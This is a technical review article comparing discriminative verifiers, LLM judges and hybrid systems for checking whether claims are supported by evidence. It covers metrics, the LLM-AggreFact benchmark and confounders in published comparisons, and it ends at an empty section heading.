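# Combining discriminative verifiers with generative language models to check factuality

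## Two kinds of factuality checker and how they are compared

A factuality checker takes a claim, usually one sentence or one fact from a large language model's answer, and decides whether the evidence supports it. Language models made this task pressing because the text they generate reads equally well whether or not anything supports it. One kind of checker writes its verdict as text, and the other returns only a score. In 2026 several research groups published hybrid checkers, which use both kinds to reach a verdict, and some reported that a pair of small models beats a single larger one. How much such a result means depends on what each system was given and how its builders scored it.

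A good test claim from Wikipedia is that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has room for 3,000. For *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) had GPT-4 write short news passages to go with this claim. In one passage, over 5,000 people have set up camp in the stadium, which held 1,500 before a recent renovation doubled its seating. The passage never mentions the number 3,000, but it supports the claim because twice 1,500 is 3,000. Another passage leaves out the renovation. It doesn't contradict the claim, but a reader can no longer work out that the stadium holds 3,000, so the correct verdict becomes "unsupported".

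A generative verifier is a language model that checks a claim by writing text. It receives an instruction, the passage and the claim in one prompt. Tang and colleagues used the same prompt to ask GPT-4 and seven other models whether the document supports everything in the claim, and requested a "yes" or "no" answer. Other prompts let the model write out its steps before the verdict (for example, the stadium held 1,500, the seating doubled, so it holds 3,000), and ordinary software then extracts the verdict from the text. A general-purpose large model prompted to give only the verdict is called an LLM judge.

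A discriminative verifier is a model trained to map a claim, with or without evidence, directly to a score or label, and it generates no text. MiniCheck-FT5, the strongest checker that Tang and colleagues trained, takes a passage and a claim and returns a number between 0 and 1. A claim that scores above 0.5 counts as supported. A good verifier might return 0.93 for the passage that mentions the renovation and 0.12 for the one that doesn't. The user can't tell from the 0.12 that the renovation was what the passage lacked, a limitation Tang and colleagues acknowledge.

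The two kinds of checker differ in training and output, not necessarily in architecture. *DiVA* (Huang, Yang and Arase, 2026) describes the usual way to build a discriminative checker, which is to add a classification or regression head to a language model. This head is a small final layer that converts the model's internal representation into a label or a number. MiniCheck-FT5 has no such head. It is based on Flan-T5, a model that can write sentences, and its score is the probability it assigns to the single output "1". Decision models, a class that appeared in 2026, are more convenient still, because the request names the possible answers and the model returns a probability for each. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) prints side by side the requests for a decision model, TypeSafe's Jev, and a large text generator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both requests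 use the same criteria for "supported", but only Astra's ends with an instruction to answer in exactly one word. Jev's doesn't need one because the answer options already fix the output.

Combining the two kinds of checker makes sense because their weaknesses are complementary. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that LLM judges are biased towards their own output, hallucinate during evaluation, give results that are hard to reproduce, and cost a lot to run. Discriminative verifiers avoid much of this, but they cannot look up information, and Huang and colleagues point out that they often lack the knowledge a verdict requires.

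### Supplied evidence and evidence that someone must find

In the stadium example, the passage came with the claim. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the web page of the LLM-AggreFact benchmark described below, calls the task of checking whether a given context logically supports a statement "grounded factuality". The verdict doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. Even if the stadium does hold 3,000 people, the right verdict for the passage without the renovation is still "unsupported". This convention suits a system that summarises documents or answers from retrieved ones, since its users want to know whether the answer came from the source.

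Checking against the world is harder because the checker isn't given a passage and has to search for evidence. *DeepFact* (2026) sets this task for long research reports written by AI systems. The checker receives one sentence and the report around it, and must label the sentence supported, inconclusive or contradictory. If any part of the sentence is bad, the whole sentence fails. Such a checker can search badly or misjudge what it finds, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate these failures. Huang and colleagues grouped their test cases by how relevant the retrieved text was, and found that accuracy was much lower when the text was irrelevant.

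Labels made for one task can be wrong for the other. Tang and colleagues left FActScore, a well-known collection of fact-checked biographies, out of their benchmark for this reason. Its annotators could have consulted different articles from the ones a model retrieves, so a fact marked "true" may be paired with a document that does not support it. Each biography contains 26 to 41 separate facts in 110 to 150 words, so comparing every fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

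### Five ways of joining the two kinds

Hybrid checkers differ mainly in where the generative model hands over to the discriminative one, or back.

- Search then score: a generative model looks for evidence, and a trained scoring module rates the claim in the light of what the search returned, as in Huang and colleagues' DiVA.
- Split then score: a generative model breaks a long answer into separate claims, and a discriminative verifier scores them one by one.
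- Score from hidden states: a small trained module takes the internal activations of a generative model, the numbers it computes on the way to its next word, and converts them into a score.
- Combine scores: a formula merges the outputs of several checkers, as in *R2VC* (2026), where a weighted sum joins an entailment model's probabilities (entailment is the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true) with signals such as agreement with a generator's label.
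- Escalate doubtful claims: a cheap verifier answers when its score is decisive and passes the remaining claims to a larger model, an arrangement called a cascade.

### Measures for yes-or-no verdicts

Suppose a checker goes through 100 claims, of which evidence supports 80.

| | Checker passes it | Checker flags it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Unsupported claims | 10 | 10 | 20 |

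Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, here (76 + 10) ÷ 100 = 86%. This is only six points better than a checker that passes everything, which would score 80%. *The Future of Facts* (2026) builds this baseline into its measure of verification. When one in ten proposed answers is wrong, a verifier must exceed 90% accuracy to be useful, because approving every answer would already score 90%.

Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of guessing the common class by giving supported and unsupported claims equal weight:

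balanced accuracy = ½ × (supported claims kept ÷ all supported claims + unsupported claims caught ÷ all unsupported claims)

For the table, this is ½ × (76/80 + 10/20) = ½ × (95% + 50%) = 72.5%. A checker that approves everything now scores 50%, the same as a coin flip.

The false-verification rate covers only the error that does the most damage in many products, an invented statement that goes out with a stamp of approval:

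false-verification rate = unsupported claims passed ÷ all unsupported claims

The false-verification rate here is 10/20 = 50%. It should be reported alongside another measure, because a checker that flags every claim has a rate of zero. Checkers with the same balanced accuracy can also have different false-verification rates. For example, a stricter checker might keep 60 of the 80 supported claims and catch 14 of the 20 unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy is ½ × (75% + 70%), again 72.5%, but its false-verification rate is 30%, and its plain accuracy drops to 74%.

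Real systems show the same pattern. Do Rosario and Atef ran Jev and GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims. Jev had higher plain accuracy, 79.8% to 78.4%. Astra had higher balanced accuracy averaged over datasets, 73.8% to 73.3%, but that gap is far too small to distinguish from chance on a sample of this size. The two differed clearly in false-verification rate, which balanced accuracy alone would not reveal. Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims, and Astra passed 14.1%.

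### Measures for rankings and scores

Some checkers have to rank answers by how factual they are, for example to pick the best of several drafts. Huang and colleagues test this with three answers to each question (one correct, one incorrect and one in between) and score the rankings with two measures.

precision at 1 = questions where the top-scored answer is the most factual one ÷ all questions

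Kendall's tau = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)

In the formula for tau, C is the number of answer pairs that the checker puts in the same order as the reference ranking, and D is the number it reverses. The formula assumes that the checker leaves no ties. Three answers make three pairs, so a checker that swaps the best two answers gets two pairs right and one wrong, which gives a tau of 1/3. Swapping the worst two gives the same tau, but precision at 1 is then 1 instead of 0 because the top answer is right. Papers often report tau times 100, so a reported 74 means that the checker orders about 87% of pairs correctly.

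AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well scores separate supported from unsupported claims without fixing a threshold:

AUROC = P(a random supported claim outscores a random unsupported one) + ½ × P(the two tie)

The statistic runs from 0.5 for random scores to 1 for perfect separation. A cascade's router has to identify which of the verifier's verdicts are wrong, so it is more important to measure how well the verifier's confidence separates its correct verdicts from its errors. Do Rosario and Atef computed the statistic both ways for Jev and got 0.868 for separating claims but only 0.722 for separating correct verdicts from errors. Quoting the higher figure would therefore overstate the case for a cascade.

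Calibration is the match between scores and frequencies. Of all claims that a well-calibrated checker scores at 0.7, evidence supports about 70%. To compute the expected calibration error, one sorts claims into bins by score and adds up the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of claims in the bin × |average score in the bin − share of supported claims in the bin|)

The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one. Lower is better. Jev's Brier score was 0.153, against 0.250 for a checker that always answers 0.5. Jev's calibration was weakest near the bottom of the scale, where annotators had marked 29% of claims with scores around 0.05 as supported.

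A checker can separate supported from unsupported claims perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives every supported claim 0.9 and every unsupported claim 0.8, its AUROC is perfect, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 it passes every claim and its balanced accuracy is 50%. Reporting both properties has been normal for some time; *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (2023) scored its fact verifiers on calibration error, accuracy and AUROC.

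### LLM-AggreFact

Most comparisons of checkers on supplied evidence use LLM-AggreFact, which Tang and colleagues assembled from existing datasets. Each entry has a document, a claim and a human label. The original release had ten datasets, and RAGTruth later became the eleventh. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 29,320 claims in the test portion. A development portion of 30,420 claims is used to set prompts and thresholds.

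| Dataset | What the claims are | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Multi-sentence news summaries | 501 | 57 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 285 | 273 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of interviews | 554 | 172 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of city council meetings | 622 | 150 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia statements, checked against their citations | 111 | 247 |
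| REVEAL | Steps in models' chains of reasoning | 400 | 1,310 |
| ClaimVerify | Sentences from AI search engines | 789 | 299 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts taken from models' answers | 376 | 1,190 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to questions from experts in 32 fields | 2,971 | 731 |
| LFQA | Long answers to "explain like I'm five" questions | 1,121 | 790 |
| RAGTruth | Answers that models wrote from retrieved documents | 15,102 | 1,269 |

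People wrote the WiCE claims. Tang and colleagues chose the other original datasets because their errors arose naturally, and excluded collections in which someone had told a model to insert errors. Several of the source datasets have a category for partial support, which the benchmark counts as "unsupported", along with contradiction and absence of support. A checker that accepts claims with small unsupported details will therefore lose points, even where a casual reader would agree with it.

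The score is the unweighted mean of the eleven balanced accuracies, so RAGTruth supplies more than half of the claims but only one eleventh of the score. The choice of average matters a lot. Jev's verdicts on Do Rosario and Atef's 495 claims score 73.3% when averaged by dataset and 79.3% when all claims are pooled. Averaging by dataset also gives some claims much more weight than others. Missing one of the 57 errors in AggreFact-CNN lowers the final score by 0.08 points, while missing one in RAGTruth lowers it by 0.004. Only about a point separates the five best published systems, so a dozen or so news summaries could account for the difference. The 95% interval that Hobbs and Hinson computed for their own system's score is about two points wide. The labels are also public, so some of the newer models may have seen them in training.

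### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

When developers report that a hybrid beats a larger model, they usually credit the combination of verifier and generative model. That conclusion is justified only if both systems had the same evidence, task-specific training, budget and output format, since a difference in any of these can produce the win by itself.

Access to evidence is the most obvious confounder. Huang and colleagues tested one small generative verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, with and without search. On general-knowledge questions, search raised its Kendall's tau (times 100) from 60.78 to 74.14, with no discriminative module in the system. If a hybrid with search beat a larger model without search by 13 points, search alone could therefore explain the whole gap. *EAVer* (2026) includes a similarly uneven comparison, though between two generative verifiers. A model with 8 billion parameters,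 trained for the task and equipped with search, reached 74.05 on macro-F1 (the average across labels of a score that balances precision and recall). Claude Opus 4.8, a far larger model, reached 72.21 without search. The result helps anyone choosing between those two set-ups, but it cannot show that the small model is better at judging a given passage.

That comparison also fails the condition on task training, which can matter just as much. When Tang and colleagues removed their synthetic examples from MiniCheck-FT5's training data, its average balanced accuracy on the original ten datasets fell from 74.7% to 59.9%, with the architecture unchanged. Hybrid experiments often train the discriminative module on the task but only prompt the generative verifier. Huang and colleagues, for example, trained their scoring module on questions from two of the six collections used for testing, but gave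 the generative verifiers only instructions. To separate the effect of the scoring head from that of the training, an experimenter would have to fine-tune the generative verifier on the same examples.

Budgets are harder to equalise because costs differ so widely. Running MiniCheck-FT5 over the benchmark's original test claims, about 13,000 of them, cost $0.24, while running GPT-4 cost $107. A hybrid is not necessarily as cheap as MiniCheck-FT5, since its generative model may search, split claims or reason at length before the discriminative verifier runs. Splitting claims into single facts raised GPT-4's cost to $212 and improved its score by 0.3 points. A comparison can wrongly favour a hybrid if the hybrid makes many model calls for each claim while its larger rival is allowed only one short answer. Do Rosario and Atef acknowledge a limit of this kind in their own test. Their prompt forbade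 Astra to write any reasoning, 407 of its 495 calls at the standard setting used no internal reasoning either, and they never ran a prompt that invited it. Their figures therefore describe a large model with its reasoning restricted, and a test at equal cost per thousand claims would have to give Astra a larger budget.

The comparison also depends on output format, which is easy to overlook. A yes-or-no verdict cannot fully rank three answers, because at least two must share a label, so a measure like Kendall's tau favours systems that return finer scores. Huang and colleagues reduced this disadvantage by asking some of the generative verifiers for scores or rankings. Scores also have a threshold that evaluators can tune, unlike a bare "yes" or "no". When Tang and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each dataset, SummaC-CV, an older discriminative verifier, rose from 62.1% to 71.3%,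 while MiniCheck-FT5 gained only 0.4 points. Removing the synthetic examples from MiniCheck-FT5's training lowered its result by 14.8 points at the fixed threshold of 0.5, but by only 6.0 points when both versions had tuned thresholds, so much of the benefit of those examples came from moving scores to the correct side of 0.5.

A tuned threshold must also be tested on claims that were not used to choose it. Cross-fitting does this by choosing the threshold on one part of the data and scoring it on another, in rotation. Do Rosario and Atef's cascade scored 75.82% when they chose the threshold on the same claims they used for scoring, and 74.10% with cross-fitting. This difference of 1.72 points is larger than the spread of the five best systems on the leaderboard. Mechanical failures can instead make a score too low. In one of their early runs, Astra returned a batch of empty answers because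 its hidden reasoning had used up the permitted output length. If they had counted these as wrong verdicts, the decision model would have won because of a configuration error.

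## Small discriminative verifiers against large language model judges

Every hybrid checker contains a discriminative verifier that could also work alone, so the generative half should be judged by how much it improves on that verifier's own score. In 2023 the usual discriminative verifier was an entailment model built for another task, and it did badly. A year later, a verifier with 770 million parameters came close to GPT-4 at checking claims against supplied evidence. By November 2026 discriminative models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, although the best of them are no longer small.

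### Entailment scorers

Entailment models learn from pairs of short texts that people have labeled according to whether the first text entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To check a claim, a developer enters the evidence as the first text and the claim as the second, and the model outputs the probability that the evidence entails the claim.

*Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* compared several verifiers on FM2, a set of claims from an adversarial game. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters classified 65.5% of the claims correctly. A classifier with 780 million parameters, trained on FM2's training claims, reached 77.0%, close to ChatGPT's 79.1%. On FEVER, a large collection of claims about Wikipedia, the small classifier reached 94.6% and ChatGPT 92.8%. Without retrieved evidence, the small classifier's accuracy fell to 59.4% on FM2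 and 77.3% on FEVER, so most of its skill came from comparing claims with evidence rather than from facts stored in the model.

The same weakness appears on LLM-AggreFact. *MiniCheck* reports that an 11-billion-parameter entailment model trained on 1.7 million pairs scored 61.0% on the original ten datasets. AlignScore, the best earlier specialised checker, scored 70.4% after training on 4.7 million examples. Tang and colleagues argue that such models fail to check every fact in a claim and struggle to combine support from several sentences, two tasks that standard entailment data rarely requires.

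Scorers of this type are also used to evaluate language models. Vectara uses one, HHEM, for a public leaderboard of how often models add unsupported content to summaries. In the table of 22 October 2026, which Hobbs and Hinson cite, HHEM flagged 6.5% to 19.2% of the summaries by the latest models of four leading developers, but only 5.6% of those by GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. At rates this low, the scorer's own mistakes matter, because if it wrongly flags one sound summary in twenty, a model that never invents anything will still show a hallucination rate of 5%.

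### How MiniCheck builds its training pairs

MiniCheck's improvement came from its training data. The main procedure for creating this data starts with a human-written claim and generates passages to go with it. One such claim contains two facts: more than 5,000 caravan members were staying at Tijuana Stadium, and the stadium holds 3,000.

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into its separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish the fact only in combination. For the capacity, one sentence gives the old figure of 1,500 and the other mentions the renovation that doubled it.
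3. GPT-4 writes a passage that contains all these sentences, under an instruction not to state the conclusions. This passage supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another passage with one sentence left out, such as the one about the renovation.
5. GPT-4 then checks that the omission matters. It receives the remaining sentence of the pair and the claim's other facts, and judges whether the missing fact still follows. If it does, Tang and colleagues discard the passage.
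6. They merge the facts into every possible smaller claim and pair each one with each passage.

A claim with *n* facts gives 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so the stadium claim gives three:

| Passage | 5,000 people stayed there | It holds 3,000 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Renovation left out | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The second row contains hard negatives, which are unsupported examples that look almost exactly like supported ones. The reduced passage has the same people, place and old capacity as the complete one and lacks only the link between 1,500 and 3,000, so a model can't reject it just by counting shared words, as it could with an article about another stadium. The same claim also appears with both labels, so the model can't learn to judge it by its plausibility. To get both passages right, it has to check whether each one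 contains the link.

Step 5 checks whether another fact in the claim implies the missing one, which would make the "unsupported" label wrong. Tang and colleagues give GPT-4 a few sentences for this check instead of the whole passage because it judges short texts more accurately.

Passages written by GPT-4 differ from real documents, so a second procedure starts from human text. It cuts a document into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each in one sentence. The procedure then removes each chunk's sentences one at a time and checks which facts in the summary still follow. It also compares each summary with the other two chunks, which may support part of it in different words. The resulting labels come from a model's judgement of the text rather than from how the text was built, so the teacher model's mistakes can enter the training data more easily.

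Together the two procedures produced about 14,000 synthetic examples. To train MiniCheck-FT5, Tang and colleagues added 21,000 human-written entailment examples that earlier models had got wrong. The base model scored 74.7% after training on this mixture, but only 61.4% after training on 163,000 ordinary entailment examples. Further training on the 14,000 synthetic examples raised AlignScore's score from 70.4% to 72.7%, even though its original training set was more than 300 times as large.

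GPT-4 averaged 75.3%, only 0.6 points above MiniCheck-FT5, at more than 400 times the cost. MiniCheck-FT5 checks all the original test claims in about 18 minutes on a GPU rented at $0.80 an hour. On individual datasets, GPT-4 led by 8.2 points on Wikipedia statements (WiCE) and by 5.2 on FactCheck-GPT, while MiniCheck-FT5 led by 7.0 on sentences from AI search engines (ClaimVerify). For a buyer who checks only one kind of text, the score on the matching dataset is a better guide than the average.

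### Decision models

A request to a decision model contains a state (here the passage and the claim), a question and a list of possible answers, each of which can have its own definition. The model returns a probability for each answer, and these add up to 1. TypeSafe released Jev, a decision model, on 15 September 2026. Jev accepts up to 255 options per question, and also answers yes-or-no questions and rates things on a scale. Cloudflare's Clef, Perplexity's Decider, Liquid AI's d1-ultra and Bespoke Labs' Nimble are also decision models.

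Unlike a decision model, MiniCheck-FT5 is a fixed-label classifier. It was trained on the labels "supported" and "unsupported" and can return only those two. A user who wants to distinguish "contradicted" from "not mentioned" would have to retrain it, whereas with a decision model the user adds an option to the request. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 early papers on decision models and traces their origins. Some entailment classifiers already accepted new labels at run time, so the novelty is mostly in the packaging: caller-defined options, several questions per call and a probability meant for software to act on.

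TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture and describes the model as "neither small nor an LLM". Open decision models show one way to get such an answer. Many are ordinary language models that see the options as letters and never write more than the first position of an answer. Suppose the model gives the letter for "supported" a probability of 0.30, the letter for "unsupported" 0.10, and all other words 0.60 together. The system ignores the other words and rescales:

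P(supported) = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75

Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens (pieces of words), with no charge for output. At 500 tokens per request, checking a thousand claims costs about two cents.

### The leaderboard in November 2026

Hobbs and Hinson copied the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard on 9 November 2026 and rechecked it on 15 November. The table below adds the best model of 2024, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which Bespoke Labs trained on synthetic data from Llama-3.1-405B.

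| Model | Developer | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 27 billion | 79.5 |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 27 billion | 79.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 27 billion | 78.7 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | Not listed | 78.7 |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | Not listed | 78.5 |
| nimble-v4 | Bespoke Labs | 9 billion | 77.8 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (2024) | Bespoke Labs | 7 billion | 77.4 |

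The best score rose by about two points in two years, while the leading model grew almost fourfold in size. At roughly constant size, the gain was even smaller, with nimble-v4 scoring only 0.4 points higher than its 2024 predecessor. The baseline for a hybrid should therefore be 77 or 78 if it is built around a small verifier, and 79 or more if it is built around a large decision model.

Large generative models score in the same range as commercial decision models. Hobbs and Hinson tested an unnamed general-purpose frontier model on a sample of 2,992 claims, where it checked each claim against its document once. It scored 79.6%, and two commercial decision models scored 78.7% and 77.8%.

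### Can wrong labels explain the slow rise?

When very different systems all stop near the same score, the labels become a suspect. Some of the human labels are probably wrong, and a checker loses points for disagreeing with them. The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let *a* be the share of "supported" labels that are wrong and *b* the share of "unsupported" labels that are wrong. If the checker's errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors, then

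measured balanced accuracy = (1 − a − b) × true balanced accuracy + (a + b) ÷ 2

If one label in ten were wrong in each class, a perfect checker would score 90%, and each point of real improvement would raise the score by only 0.8 points. The observed rise of 2.1 points would then correspond to a real rise of 2.6. Noise at this level would halve the remaining room for improvement, but it couldn't make rapid progress look slow. For label errors alone to limit a perfect checker to 79.5%, about one label in five would have to be wrong in each class.

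The individual datasets don't seem to share one ceiling. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4 scored 59.2% in 2024, and the six highest-ranked systems of November 2026 score between 59.0% and 60.6%. This looks like a ceiling, but wrong labels would lower a checker's balanced accuracy from a true 85% to 60% only if more than a third of the labels in each class were wrong. Documents that leave out part of what the annotators relied on, or an unusual standard for "supported", could have the same effect.

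RAGTruth shows no such limit. The best 2024 model scored 84.0% there and nimble-v4-max scores 90.5%, and that gain accounts for more than a quarter of the two-year rise. Scores on AggreFact-CNN also have room to improve. The five leading decision models score between 63.9% and 67.6% on these news summaries, but Hobbs and Hinson's combination of several models reached 76.5%. That figure depends on only 57 unsupported claims, but even the lower end of its 95% interval (69.8% to 83.0%) is above all five scores.

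Label noise is therefore a plausible partial explanation, and it is strongest for ExpertQA. Measuring the noise would require re-annotating the same claims. Results on newer, cleaner benchmarks can't replace that work because they use different claims and different measures. For example, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored 81.2 on ClearFacts, a refined set of 1,590 claims, but that score is a macro-F1 and can't be compared with its 77.4% balanced accuracy.

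### Accuracy and calibration against generative models

*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared decision models with generative models on a much wider range of tasks. It tested 25 configurations on 10,938 questions with fixed answer options from ten fields, only one of which was factuality. The generative models had to write out their probabilities.

| Model | How it answers | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
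|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | Writes, no reasoning | 80.9% | 0.116 | 0.297 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Writes after reasoning | 80.4% | 0.078 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Writes after reasoning | 79.5% | 0.101 | 0.319 |
| SII-Decision-27B | Returns probabilities | 79.2% | 0.015 | 0.279 |
| Jev | Returns probabilities | 78.4% | 0.053 | 0.287 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Writes, no reasoning | 73.8% | 0.170 | 0.446 |

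The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all options, so on a yes-or-no question it is twice the score under the earlier definition. Jev's score of 0.287 is not comparable with its 0.153 on claims from LLM-AggreFact.

The rows for Qwen3.8-27B and SII-Decision-27B are the most informative because Duan and colleagues built the second model from the first. They let Qwen reason, recorded its final probabilities, and trained it to give the same probabilities immediately. This required no human labels or stronger teacher model. SII-Decision-27B came within 0.3 points of Qwen's accuracy with reasoning, and it answers a typical query in about a tenth of a second. A model may therefore need to reason during training but not when it checks a claim.

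Decision models do especially well on questions about supplied text. The open decision models SII-Decision-27B and Kev-27B were the two most accurate configurations on document understanding, where reasoning hardly helped the generative models. In medicine, finance and law, the best decision model was three to six points behind the best generative one. GPT-6-Luna ranked first or second in all three fields without reasoning, so the gap probably reflects a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of reasoning. Long inputs remain difficult for both kinds of model. Jev's accuracy on one set of documents fell from 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000.

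Jev's low expected calibration error should be read with caution, because the measure considers only the model's top answer, and a weak model can have a low error if it is suitably unsure. Duan and colleagues also gave Jev problems whose exact probabilities follow from the numbers in the question. In one set of 100, the question gave the frequencies of four labels and no other clue. Jev chose the most frequent label every time, but gave it an average probability of 89% when the true figure was 36%. Jev's number may express confidence that it has picked the best option, which would explain how its calibration error could still be low. The most frequent label was the best option in these problems, but it would still usually be wrong. A passage normally settles whether a claim is supported, so this failure matters less for fact-checking, except where the evidence leaves the question open.

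Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Typedbench*, found the opposite error on other tasks. They generated support tickets, phishing emails and similar items whose correct labels follow from written rules. Even a perfectly calibrated model has some calibration error in a finite sample, so they simulated how much to expect by chance and compared each model's error with that. Jev was underconfident on every question in their main test. But when they removed the information that decided between two priority levels, Jev still gave a probability of 0.89 to the level it rated most likely, where a careful reader would have split the probability between the two. Jev's accuracy on ticket priority also varied by 24 points across different friendly phrasings of the same rule.

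Results elsewhere are just as uneven. Among the studies that Tang and Zheng reviewed, one on coding crash reports found that Jev overstated how often features occurred, giving 4.8% instead of 2.7%. In another, swapping the names "yes" and "no" while keeping their definitions cut Jev's AUROC from 0.815 to 0.581. A third found that some cheap generative models overtook Jev on calibration after adjusting only the temperature, a number that spreads or sharpens probabilities. The advantage in Duan and colleagues' table is real, but it is over probabilities that a model writes out, which developers can improve on with little effort. Anyone who plans to act on a decision model's probabilities should check them on labelled claims from the intended source, with the intended wording.

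### Small models that write their reasoning

Small verifiers can also be generative. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) built HalluGuard from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. It reasons in writing, gives a verdict and justifies it from the document. Its training data pairs good and bad answers to the same claim. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the good answers, a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the bad ones, and two other large models had to agree on which was better. Training raised the model's average score on LLM-AggreFact from 73.8% to 75.7%. Most of the gain came from WiCE (68.9% to 80.1%) and ClaimVerify (64.8% to 73.6%), while its score on AggreFact-CNN fell from 64.9% to 61.1%. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scores 1.7 points higher on average but is almost twice as large, and both models score 84.0% on RAGTruth.

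*Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) allows a comparison between models closer in size. It prompts a model to find what the document states outright and then decide what it implies, as a pupil might in a reading test. A model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 56.3% before training and 73.6% after learning this routine from a larger model. On the same eleven datasets, MiniCheck-FT5, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 75.0%, and FactCG, a discriminative verifier with 0.4 billion, scored 75.6%. The small generative model therefore remained slightly behind both verifiers even after training, though the systems also differed in training data.

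More reasoning doesn't always help larger models either. Ye and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter version scored 76.3% with the guided steps, while its variant for long, free reasoning scored 74.5% and used more than five times as many tokens.

*SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) requires even more output from a 3-billion-parameter model. The model matches phrases in the claim to phrases in the source, reasons through them, and returns a verdict, a confidence, an error type and a suggested correction. Given a claim that 60% of participants "significantly improved" and a source that mentions only improvement, it identifies "significantly" as the unsupported word.

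On ClearFacts, SEVA reached a macro-F1 of 69.0, close to GPT-4o-mini's 69.8 but well below Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's 81.2. The 12-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of writing an answer rather than giving only a score, because the MiniCheck model is more than twice as large as SEVA and was trained on 57,000 examples, compared with SEVA's 5,000. MiniCheck-FT5, which is a quarter of SEVA's size, scored 68.3. Before reinforcement learning, 28% of SEVA's answers were not valid structured output, a problem that models giving only a score don't have.

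SEVA's explanations deserve some caution. Yuan and colleagues report an "alignment quality" of 0.997, but their formula gives points for filled-in fields, permitted labels and phrases of reasonable length, without testing whether the quoted phrase decides the claim. The score shows that the model has learned the form of a good explanation, but a human reviewer would still have to judge the content.

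### Why training on labels suits scoring

One argument for using a discriminative model when only a score is needed is that its training minimises the error in P(label | passage, claim), which is the quantity the user wants. A model that learns by imitating written reasoning is trained to predict every word, so if an explanation has 150 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict supplies one of 151 terms in the training objective. Rewards can give the verdict more weight, but SEVA was designed to reward reasoning more than the label, giving about 0.63 for sound reasoning with the wrong label and about 0.28 for the right label with poor reasoning.

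Statistics has an older version of this argument, and its vocabulary invites confusion. There, a "generative classifier" is a model of how probable a text is under each label. It reaches a verdict through Bayes' rule:

P(label | text) ∝ P(text | label) × P(label)

A discriminative verifier never writes a verdict or a reason. The textbook finding that discriminative classifiers tend to outperform generative ones when training examples are plentiful concerns this kind of model, and isn't direct evidence about a language model that reasons in words.

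Experiments that hold the training fixed suggest that labels matter more than the form of the output. Tang and Zheng describe one in which researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same task in two ways. The version trained to generate its answer, with a score read from the probabilities of the label words, reached an AUROC of 0.950. The version with a decision-model readout reached 0.972, and after adjustment the two had equal calibration errors. In a test on images, a dedicated scoring head and the ordinary word probabilities both gave an accuracy of 0.761. Most papers in the review made no such comparison, so their accuracy results can't show that the readout itself helps.

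### Does a judge have to be a frontier model?

If a cheap language model judges as well as an expensive one, comparing a small verifier with the most expensive judge exaggerates the savings. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether cheaper models judge as well, using eight general-purpose models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For each of 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page, the models judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. One altered claim was that the Taylor series is a finite sum. The cited calculus textbook was relevant but did not support the claim, because it describes an infinite sum.

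Price did not reliably predict quality. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.6, cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, GPT-OSS-120B. On relevance, GPT-5-mini had the highest F1 at 0.908, ahead of Opus at 0.866, for less than a twentieth of Opus's price. On factual support, Opus scored highest at 0.750 and GPT-OSS-120B lowest at 0.649, but all the 95% intervals overlapped.

The data are too weak to support Leung and colleagues' conclusion that the judges are statistically indistinguishable on factual support. Only 18.4% of the pairs, about 115, were truly supported, which makes the intervals wide. All eight judges also rated the same pairs, so a paired test could find a difference even where separate intervals overlap. Every claim came from a single report with deliberately planted errors.

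GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18.3% of the supported claims and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47.0%, although their F1 scores were only 0.022 apart. The judges caught between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of alteration, so their main fault was rejecting too many supported claims. The study supports using a mid-priced judge as the baseline in cost comparisons, but it included no discriminative verifier, so it does not support replacing the judge with one.

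### The threshold objection

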